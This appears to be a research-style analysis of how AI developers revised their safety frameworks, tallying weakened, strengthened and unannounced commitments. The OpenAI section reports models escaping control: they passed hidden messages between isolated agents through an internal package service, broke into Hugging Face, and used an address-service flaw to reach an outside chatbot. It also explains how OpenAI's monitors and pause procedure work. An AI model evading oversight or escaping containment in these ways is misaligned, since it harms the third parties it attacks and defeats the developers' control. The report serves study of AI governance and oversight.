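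Anthropic also withdrew a promise to describe some of its warning signs in advance. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it would include, where possible, the test results that would indicate a model was no longer safe to store under the ASL-2 standard. Readers could then have compared later results with criteria set beforehand. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That may be true, but readers now have to assess the criteria and the results at the same time.

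Anthropic also narrowed the rule for updates between Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, it would publish a discussion of any newly released model that was significantly more capable than those in the most recent Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it instead compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards.

Suppose capability has a simple score and a gain of 15 points is significant. The latest Risk Report covers a model that scores 100. Anthropic then releases one that scores 115, with an analysis, and later one that scores 125. The last model needs its own discussion under version 3.0, because it scores 25 points more than the one in the Risk Report, but not under version 3.4, because the gain over the 115-point model Anthropic has just analysed is only 10 points.

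The update rule no longer requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of each model, though it can still do so, as it often does in system cards. The change avoids repeating much the same analysis for similar models, and the next Risk Report is due within six months. But small changes between models could add up to a large one in that time.

For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the update rule now covers risks from misalignment and automated research, but no longer from chemical and biological weapons. Weapons risks come mainly from outside users, so the exclusion is sensible unless someone steals the model.

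A change in what employees can read may also affect outsiders. Under version 3.0, Anthropic shared complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance and relied on them to object if the public version left out too much. Since version 3.4, it has had to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, while others with regular clearance get a minimally redacted one. Anthropic said some details are too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Two hundred is still a lot of readers, but Anthropic selects them, and its choice affects how well they serve as a check on the public version.

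Outside access has grown in the meantime, because Anthropic now aims to have independent reviewers comment publicly on near-complete versions of its Risk Reports.

### When the information arrives by another route

A company that withdraws a promise to share information may still have to share it by law. GovAI notes that the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with the quarterly reports that California requires and the safety reports that developers prepare under the European Union's code of practice. If a law requires the company to give the same people the same information at the same time, repeating the duty in a voluntary policy adds little, and the legal duty is more secure because the company can't repeal it.

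By that standard, these reporting duties don't fully replace Anthropic's notice clause. The reports go to California and the European Union, but the clause promised notice to the US federal government. The clause set no deadline, but a notice about a particular model would normally come sooner than a quarterly report, which may arrive months after a company decides that the model needs stronger protections. The clause was therefore withdrawn in substance, even if some government eventually learns much the same facts.

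A renamed report is a simpler case, because readers care about what it contains, so Zhu matches commitments by subject. Version 2.2 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of other improvements. Version 3.0 does not include this trigger. Zhu first coded it as removed but changed this to weakened, because the regular schedule of Risk Reports serves a similar purpose. Likewise, Anthropic did not withdraw its promise to publish risk assessments when it replaced the old summaries with Risk Reports.

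A revision can affect the public and government officials differently. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would "likely" share the evaluation details with the US government if it kept a model from public release. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic had never promised the public this information before, but officials may now receive less, because they can no longer expect details that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish.

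## Commitments that were tightened

Developers have added promises as well as withdrawn them, often in the same revision. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause but also promised to publish regular assessments of the dangers its models pose.

A commitment has been tightened if the new text rules out a decision that the old text allowed. This is a better test than Zhu's labels "strengthened" and "added", which don't show that the company now has to behave differently.

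Much of the new text in revised frameworks doesn't tighten a commitment. In version 3.1 of its policy, for example, Anthropic stated that it was free to pause development even when the policy didn't require it, but acknowledged that this had already been true under version 3.0. Publishing a goal also doesn't tighten a commitment if the company can miss the goal without breaking a promise.

Other additions count as tightening but do not bind immediately. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold has no effect until a model comes close to it, and Anthropic rewrote its weapons thresholds less than a year later.

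### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the catastrophic risks from all its deployed models taken together. Since version 3.0 of its safety policy, it must also publish an analysis if an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. This tightened the policy, because Anthropic could previously use a powerful unreleased model for its own research without telling the public anything about it.

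Anthropic had published a similar report on sabotage before its policy required one. Version 3.0 of the policy extended the reporting to other catastrophic risks and set a schedule for it.

The duty to publish is binding and easy to check, since anyone can see whether seven months have passed without a report. The duty to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks is much weaker. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. On this view, Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". This slightly overstates the case, because the policy still requires ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The criticism does apply to Risk Reports, which require Anthropic to explain a release but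 don't prevent one.

The August 2026 report is the best evidence so far that these documents can help outsiders scrutinize a developer's reasoning. Anthropic had put its reasoning on automated research in writing, so METR could examine it and publish its doubts. But there is no sign that the report delayed a model.

### The Trust's new powers

In version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees who help oversee the company. According to Anthropic, the Trust may now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval. The company must also brief the trustees regularly.

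The power to approve reviewers is the firmest of these changes. A company that picks its own reviewer has an obvious reason to pick a sympathetic one, and Anthropic now needs the Trust's agreement. The power to request a review could matter more, because the Trust can use it even when the policy doesn't require a full outside review. The policy requires one only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. But Anthropic describes this as a power to request a review, not to order one, so its value depends partly on how the company responds.

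The briefings probably changed the least. Anthropic said it was "formalizing" them, which suggests they were already taking place. A written requirement still makes them harder to drop, for example during a dispute between the trustees and management.

Anthropic gave no reason for these changes when it announced them. They address a weakness in version 3.0, which relied heavily on the company's own written arguments. A veto can influence a company even if it is never used, since managers may avoid proposing a reviewer they expect the Trust to reject. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

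Anthropic also expanded the channels employees can use to report violations of the policy, and added an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. It made these changes in a companion document, which it released internally in February 2026 and published in March. Someone comparing only the versions of the main policy would miss them.

### Goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but not to achieve the goals in it. The goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and policy proposals for governments. thezvi suspects that Anthropic keeps the goals out of the main policy because it updates them so often.

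Anthropic removes goals from the Roadmap in several ways. In April 2026, it removed the goal of launching ambitious "moonshot" research projects because it had launched them, and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects. It also completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 19 October, it removed a goal titled "Upholding Claude's Constitution" and marked it as "retired". The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Anthropic had set that version of the goal a little over three months earlier.

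The goal of outdoing outside bug hunters, which Anthropic removed the same day, is the best example of how the Roadmap can be useful. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions from its bug bounties, against three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

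Anthropic met this goal nearly three months early. It set the test in advance, so a failure would have been embarrassing, but it also judged the result itself. The goal may have had little effect on what the company did, because a system that finds flaws so much faster is worth building anyway. A goal that slows down a product or costs a lot of money will be a harder test of the Roadmap.

### New risks at Google DeepMind

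In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. Flynn and colleagues define the level as powerful manipulative ability that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. Google DeepMind must review a safety case before it launches a model that has reached this level.

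Google DeepMind could previously have launched such a model without that review, so the addition tightens the framework. How much depends on which contexts the company treats as high-stakes and how much harm it considers severe. Flynn and colleagues say the new level builds on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people. The European Union's code of practice, which also covers manipulation, may have given the company another reason to add the level.

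The same revision expanded the rules on misalignment. The earlier framework took an exploratory approach, with warning levels for models that begin to reason deceptively. The new one also covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It links this danger to the thresholds for AI research, because a company would probably use a model that can do such research in its own development work.

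The new requirement for a safety case before large-scale internal use could block a use Google DeepMind badly wants, since a model that speeds up research is most valuable inside the company that made it. But the company also dropped "can" from its threshold for accelerating research. Read literally, the rule may therefore not require approval until internal use has already changed the pace of research. Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests, so it may well begin a review sooner, but this part of the framework doesn't clearly require it to.

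Zhu found seven strengthened commitments and eight new ones in that revision, along with 17 that Google DeepMind had weakened, removed or relocated. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Of the 39 existing commitments that Zhu traced, 16 changed materially, and ten of those became stronger. Google DeepMind also added eleven commitments.

The most visible addition was a set of tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones in certain risk categories. According to Flynn and colleagues, they help Google DeepMind "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". The new levels should therefore lead the company to study some models earlier, which could leave more time to prepare safeguards, but Flynn and colleagues do not describe any rule that would hold back a model at one of these levels.

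### Meta's 57 additions

Meta added more commitments than any other developer when it released version 2 of its framework in April 2026. Zhu traced 49 commitments from version 1.1 and found 57 new ones, so the revision roughly doubled the total. Those 57 make up a third of all additions in Zhu's 12 comparisons. Meta also strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 11.

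A framework with more commitments gives outsiders more to check, but the number added depends partly on how a company divides up its sentences. For example, a developer that introduces an annual safety report counts as adding three commitments if it states separately who will write the report, what it will contain and when it will appear, but may count as adding only one if it puts all of this in a single sentence.

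To test how much this kind of splitting matters, Zhu grouped changes by the framework section they appeared in. This reduced 392 material changes to 170 units across the eight revisions that developers gave some account of, including Meta's. The 57 additions are therefore better evidence of how much detail Meta added than of how much stricter its framework became.

The new evidence test for high-risk models could require Meta to withhold a model that its executives want to release. It isn't among the 57 because Zhu counts it as part of a weakened commitment.

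California's law on safety frameworks took effect three months before Meta expanded its framework. This gave large developers a reason to write fuller documents, but the timing doesn't show that the law prompted Meta's expansion.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

The measures OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 interrupted its work, but they were not revisions to its framework. They followed an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site, describes how the models escaped their controls. They wrote files to an internal service for managing software packages to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Through the same service, they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing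 AI models.

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A second problem followed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI later designated the model as Critical. Eleven days after that disclosure, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed what the company had stopped. The table also includes a later pause that 日本時事新聞 reported.

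| What OpenAI stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet | Began right after the break-in; OpenAI then cleared each kind of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
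| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Much of it still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a second escape to the internet | 20 September to 1 October |

OpenAI also widened its monitoring. It had concentrated on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, and left out some work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

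The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text. If they find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

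OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If running a model takes 1,000 hours of processor time, monitoring it adds about 200, which is a sixth of the total, so The Next Web overstated the share when it called it a fifth of the machine. The share is smaller still if one counts the computing power used to update the model during training. Monitoring nevertheless regularly uses a large amount of computing power that OpenAI could have used to train or run its models.

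The September incident tested the new system. An agent in training used a flaw in the settings of an internet address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Its August procedure implies a limit of one hour for the most serious alerts, though OpenAI may not have put this alert in that class. The company has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this does not shorten the time before someone decides to give the order.

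These measures changed what OpenAI did, but some of them followed from limits it had set in 2025 on developing Critical models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) makes this connection and notes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. When OpenAI stopped unprotected work on Astra, it was therefore mostly keeping an earlier promise, though it acted before it was sure that the promise applied. The monitoring rule goes further than the 2025 limits because it also covers models like Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High.

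OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is plausible for the extra monitoring of Astra, which OpenAI introduced after finding that the model might be Critical, but less so for the pause in the research clusters, which OpenAI says began immediately after the break-in.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced

In August, OpenAI also announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web described this as a rewrite. OpenAI used looser wording, saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations.

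It is less clear who is doing the work. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) traces that claim to the *Financial Times* and reports that OpenAI disputes it, saying the team still exists.

By early December 2026, OpenAI appeared not to have published a rewritten framework, so its requirements are unknown outside the company. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, is the closest thing to a preview. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would be much stricter than the 2025 framework, which ties its limits on development to the Critical threshold. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework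 to codify its practices.

In November, OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce during research. These rules are stricter and more specific than much of the 2025 framework, but OpenAI published them as a description of its practice and could relax them without amending the framework.

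## The net direction of revisions

A safety framework works like a ratchet if its developer strengthens commitments but never weakens them. It erodes if its commitments become weaker overall, even if the developer strengthens some of them. A third possibility is turnover, where the developer weakens old commitments while adding new ones. The framework can then grow longer and cover more risks even as most of its original commitments become weaker.

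One clear weakening with nothing to offset it disproves a strict ratchet. Erosion and turnover are harder to tell apart, because old commitments loosen in both. They differ in whether the new commitments are worth as much as what the developer gave up, which can't be determined by counting. It also matters whether the new commitments last. After version 1.0, for example, Anthropic added a promise to notify the US government, but it had dropped that promise by version 3.0.

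Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its policy, but some readers expected revisions almost always to tighten it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader wrote that people had expected changes like "adjusting mitigations as they learned more", not the company dropping its if-then commitments. Karnofsky replied that he would never have agreed to policies that would "only change in the details", because a completely new kind of risk management is likely to change dramatically. That is a fair point about how much a framework should change, but a dramatic change could also make a framework stricter.

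### Changes to existing commitments

Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Weakening changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. In the table, "weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments, and the last column counts every added commitment as a strengthening.

| Revision | Existing commitments | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Weakening share | Share with additions |
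|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 65% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 74% | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 22% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft, first to second | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% |
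| Naver, first to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 46% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | 50% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% | 11% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 55% |

Zhu's figures for Google DeepMind's version 3.0 differ by one change between tables, so that version's weakening share is either 74% or 71%. The overall share is 75% in both cases.

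The 75% is a share of changes, and many commitments didn't change. Across the twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of their existing commitments, strengthened about 14%, and left the other 43% as they were. A commitment was therefore somewhat more likely than not to get through a revision without becoming weaker.

The result doesn't depend on any one company. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings, but the share of weakenings is still 67% without them. Leaving out Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI raises it to 78%. If each revision counts equally, however many changes it contains, the average share is 69%.

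There is little evidence that developers have started to tighten their frameworks. Two of the three exceptions, from Google DeepMind and Meta, date from April 2026, but Anthropic's version 3.0 and xAI's latest revision also came out in 2026, and both mostly weakened existing commitments. The share was 78% for revisions before 2026 and 72% for later ones.

These figures leave out seven revisions. Zhu traced one of them separately, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found four weakened commitments, one new one and none strengthened. Some of the other six tightened commitments. For example, Anthropic gave its Trust more power in version 3.2. But those six would need to have strengthened about 160 more commitments than they weakened to bring the overall share of weakenings down to half. That is very unlikely, because even Anthropic's rewrite for version 3.0 made only 60 material changes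 to existing commitments.

The method could also produce a majority of weakenings, because Zhu counts a deleted promise as a weakening but leaves new promises out of the 75% figure. Leaving out deletions too would make the comparison fairer. In the eight revisions that developers gave some account of, excluding removed and relocated commitments lowers the weakening share only from 78% to 73%.

The limit on how strong wording can get probably also explains some of the imbalance, but not most of it. A promise that already says "will" is at the top of Zhu's ladder, so its wording can be weakened but not strengthened. But a developer can still strengthen the promise itself by covering more models, lowering a threshold or involving outsiders, and most of the material changes Zhu found were of this broader kind.

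### Counting what developers added

The other way to make the comparison fairer is to include new commitments. Developers added 173 in the twelve revisions. If every one counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up 230 of about 480 material changes, or 48%. Weakenings are still the majority in six of the twelve revisions, and one revision is evenly split.

Meta has a large effect on this figure because it added 57 commitments. Without Meta, weakenings would make up 55% of all changes. Naver's additions are also somewhat inflated. The only public English record of its 2024 framework is a summary page, so some promises that look new may have been in the full document.

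A count more generous to developers would treat Zhu's mixed changes as strengthenings, which would lower the share from 75% to 58%. The most generous count would also add all the new commitments, which would lower it to 37%.

Neither the 75% nor the 48% shows whether frameworks have become weaker overall. The 75% leaves out new promises, and the 48% counts each one fully in the developer's favor, even if it only says that the company "may" do something. If a developer replaced a promise to pause with ten promises to publish routine information, only one change in eleven, or 9%, would be a weakening when additions are counted, though many people would consider the framework much weaker.

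Counting the commitments in each framework is another test, because a developer that replaces the commitments it drops should end up with at least as many as before. Meta's total roughly doubled. Google DeepMind's rose from 33 in version 2.0 to 39 in version 3.0, and xAI's from 42 in early 2025 to 48 by the end of the year. Anthropic's fell from 73 in version 1.0 to 69 in version 2.2 and 60 in version 3.0. These counts are rough, but they provide no evidence that Anthropic has added more commitments than it dropped.

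### Scores before and after revision

Scoring whole frameworks partly solves the counting problem, because evaluators can give some commitments more weight than others. When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study by Stelling and colleagues, the researchers rescored both and listed the criteria on which each lost points.

xAI lost points on five of the 65 criteria after its August 2025 revision: outside checks of its safeguards, outside replication of its tests, external audits, procedures for escalating problems, and sharing information. The drop for escalation partly reflects a change in how xAI would deal with law enforcement. In February it had committed to notify them "immediately", but in August it said only that it "may notify" them.

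Google DeepMind lost points on four criteria in version 3.0: monitoring whether safeguards still work, defining thresholds, stating how much risk is acceptable, and providing internal advice and challenge. Its score on the last fell because the company had previously named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

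These lists contain only losses, so they can't show the net direction. By Zhu's count, xAI also strengthened ten commitments and added seven in the same revision. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, and Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only developer to cover all four risk areas they looked for.

Later revisions removed some of the text that earned the best scores. Anthropic received 100% for how often it would evaluate its models, because it was the only developer to set the frequency by both time and computing power. Naver received 90% on this criterion for its quarterly tests and sixfold trigger. Both companies dropped those rules in 2026. Anthropic's 90% for sharing information with governments and other developers also rested partly on its promise to notify the US government. A new assessment would probably mark Anthropic down on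 these criteria, though its Risk Reports could earn it points elsewhere.

A good practice can also disappear from the whole industry. Most developers scored 0% on committing to look for previously unknown risks, but the Beta version of OpenAI's framework had included a "dedicated workstream" for finding and adding new categories of risk.

SaferAI, which produced this study, had previously graded companies using a different method. According to Longterm Wiki, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 after the October 2024 revision, which fits Zhu's finding that most of the changes in that revision weakened the framework.

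A more recent comparison shows no clear direction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, graded the companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), followed in July and used evidence up to 3 June. The table compares the grades with Zhu's weakening share for the revision each company made between the two editions.

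| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Revision in between | Weakening share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Version 3.0 | 93% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | None | n/a |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Version 3.1 | 38% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Version 2 | 46% |
| xAI | D+ | D | December 2025 text | 25% |

Anthropic's grade rose after it weakened nearly every existing commitment that it changed, while Google DeepMind's and xAI's grades fell after revisions that mostly strengthened their existing commitments. This suggests that counting weakened and strengthened commitments doesn't capture what the experts care about.

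The grades are also crude evidence. None moved by more than one step, and the seven experts on the July panel each chose their own weights. They also considered other evidence, including companies' answers to a survey, so a grade could change for reasons unrelated to the framework's text.

The panel was much more negative about pause commitments. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0, its most important revision. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies had "backed away from earlier commitments" to match their safety measures to their systems' abilities. The index still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade in the industry, and a better one than before.

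### Weighing Anthropic's version 3.0

The net direction of Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 depends heavily on how the changes are weighted. The revision weakened 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. For the 30 gains to balance the 56 losses, the average gain would have to matter almost twice as much as the average loss. This is conceivable, because a duty to publish a full risk assessment every few months could matter more than several minor procedural rules. But the losses include the promise to pause, which many readers considered the most important commitment in the policy.

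GovAI, for example, struggled to weigh the changes against each other. Its initial reaction was "rather negative", mostly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment. After a closer look, it became more positive and thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap helped to make up for the loss. It still believed that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

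Much of the disagreement is about how much the promise to pause was worth, which depends on the chance that it would have made Anthropic stop when the company would otherwise have carried on. Suppose that stopping is worth 100 points and the new reporting duties are worth 10. Anthropic's policy then improved if the chance was 5%, because the promise was worth only 5 points, but got worse if the chance was 20%, because the promise was worth 20.

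The chance is low if Anthropic would have rewritten or ignored the promise when it became hard to keep, as GovAI suspected. It is also low if the company would have paused without any promise, as it did several times in 2026. Nobody can observe this chance directly, so people who agree about every change in the text can still disagree about whether the policy became weaker overall.

Readers should find it easier to agree about particular parts of the policy than about the revision as a whole. The limits on what Anthropic may train or release became looser, while most of the important additions require the company to explain its decisions. A single figure for the whole revision hides this difference.

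### The direction of actual safeguards

A company's safeguards can improve while its written commitments weaken. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, it kept all its existing protections, many of them built under the old policy. thezvi, summarising the company's own review of the old policy, lists the ASL-3 safeguards among the policy's successes. Safeguards may be less likely to weaken than written commitments, since keeping a working filter is usually easier than building one.

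Developers can also fail to follow their written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on the model's abilities and risks, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also point out that Grok 4 exceeded thresholds for hacking ability set in the company's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version a month later.

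Loosening a commitment may affect safeguards only after a delay. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says one original goal of such policies was to create "forcing functions". A company that has said a model is unsafe without certain protections will try hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. If that works, today's safeguards partly reflect promises made two or three years ago, and dropping promises in 2026 may not affect safeguards until the next generation of protections is due.

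Better safeguards also don't guarantee lower risk, because models are becoming more capable. Suppose a company improves its filters from blocking 95% of dangerous requests to blocking 99%, so the share that gets through falls from 5% to 1%. If the newer model's answers are ten times as dangerous, the expected harm from the same number of dangerous requests still doubles.

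## Changelogs, redlines and unannounced changes

Comparing two versions of a safety framework line by line takes hours, so most readers rely on the developer's account of the changes. How much they can learn depends on the form of that account.

### What a reader can check

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it gave four reasons: stronger models would need safeguards that took more planning, frequent releases called for faster tests, more companies were building frontier models, and OpenAI had learned from experience. Readers can judge whether these reasons justify a revision, but they can't tell from them which commitments changed.

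A reader can check each item in a changelog against the old and new versions of the framework to see whether the developer described it fairly, but can't tell from the changelog alone whether it lists every change. OpenAI introduced its twelve items with the words "Key changes include", so there may be others.

A redline shows every edit, but the reader has to work out which ones matter. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy contains 15 marked passages. Zhu found that six were editorial, such as a new date, and that the other nine amounted to five material changes. In its published material, Anthropic does not say whether two of those five changes made the commitment stronger or weaker.

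Stelling and colleagues argue that without both changelogs and justifications, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. For example, a redline can show that a developer raised a threshold, but readers also need to know whether the developer had learned something that made the higher threshold reasonable.

Readers also need the old text to see what changed. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has removed the first three from the site that hosts the framework. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". Readers cannot check whether the tiers went up or down.

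Of the 19 revisions in Zhu's records, five came with a redline, all from Anthropic. Six came with a changelog and four with only a prose announcement. The other four, all from xAI, had no redline, changelog or announcement.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu's measure of unannounced change is the silent revision rate. For each material change, Zhu asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There are three possible answers:

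- **Announced:** The reader would learn both. Meta, for instance, listed its change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in its changelog.
- **Partly announced:** The account points to the commitment, or to a recognisable group of commitments, but not to the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence", which doesn't reveal that it had halved how often it would discuss improvements.
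- **Silent:** The account doesn't point to the change at all.

A change is "silent" if the developer's own publications don't announce it, whatever the developer's motive. An announcement in an employee's personal blog post doesn't count.

The rate has a strict form, which treats partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

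Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The difference between them is the share of changes that the developer partly announced.

Zhu found 27 material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, of which 14 were announced, 10 partly announced and 3 silent. The share of unannounced changes is 11% if only the silent ones count (the lenient rate) and 48% if the partly announced ones count too (the strict rate).

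Google described this revision in six short items, some much more informative than others. One item lists the thresholds for which the company raised its recommended security level and gives the new level. Another reads "Included more detail on our risk management process", so readers have to search several pages of text to find out which commitments changed and how.

This was the lowest strict rate among the eight revisions Zhu traced that came with a changelog or prose announcement but no redline. Even so, Google clearly announced the changes to eight of the ten commitments it strengthened, but to none of the six it weakened.

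### How much developers leave out

The table covers those eight revisions.

| Revision | Type of account | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Changelog | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Changelog | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
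| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Changelog | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Changelog | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to second | Changelog | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, first to 2.0 | Prose | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The developers' accounts clearly disclosed 140 of the 392 changes, or 36%. Changes to governance rules were the least likely to be disclosed, with 78% not clearly disclosed, compared with 46% of changes to the scope of evaluations, the most likely to be disclosed. There is no sign of improvement over time. The share of changes not clearly disclosed was 60% for the three revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five since.

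The strict figure is more dependable than the lenient one. Before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate was 67%, close to the final result. The lenient rate was 53%, and it fell when Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. It is fairly safe to conclude that developers clearly identify only about a third of their changes, but less certain how many they fail to mention at all.

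Both rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If Zhu counts a whole section as announced when the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made the same measurement for safety standards in other industries, so it is hard to know whether AI developers are unusually bad at announcing changes.

The pooled rates leave out xAI because Zhu doesn't calculate a rate for a revision published without an account of its changes. xAI made 88 material changes across its four revisions. Counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The rate is a poor basis for ranking companies because a developer can stay out of the statistics by not publishing an account of its changes.

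### Prose announcements and changelogs

Changelogs did not reveal far more than prose announcements. The strict rate was 70% for the three revisions with prose accounts and 61% for the five with changelogs, a gap of 8.5 points before rounding.

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Zhu considered all 56 ways of labeling three of the eight revisions "prose". About one in eight of these labelings produces a gap at least as large as the real one, so eight revisions are too few to show a clear difference.

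Length doesn't seem to help much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%, while Google's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and a rate of 48%.

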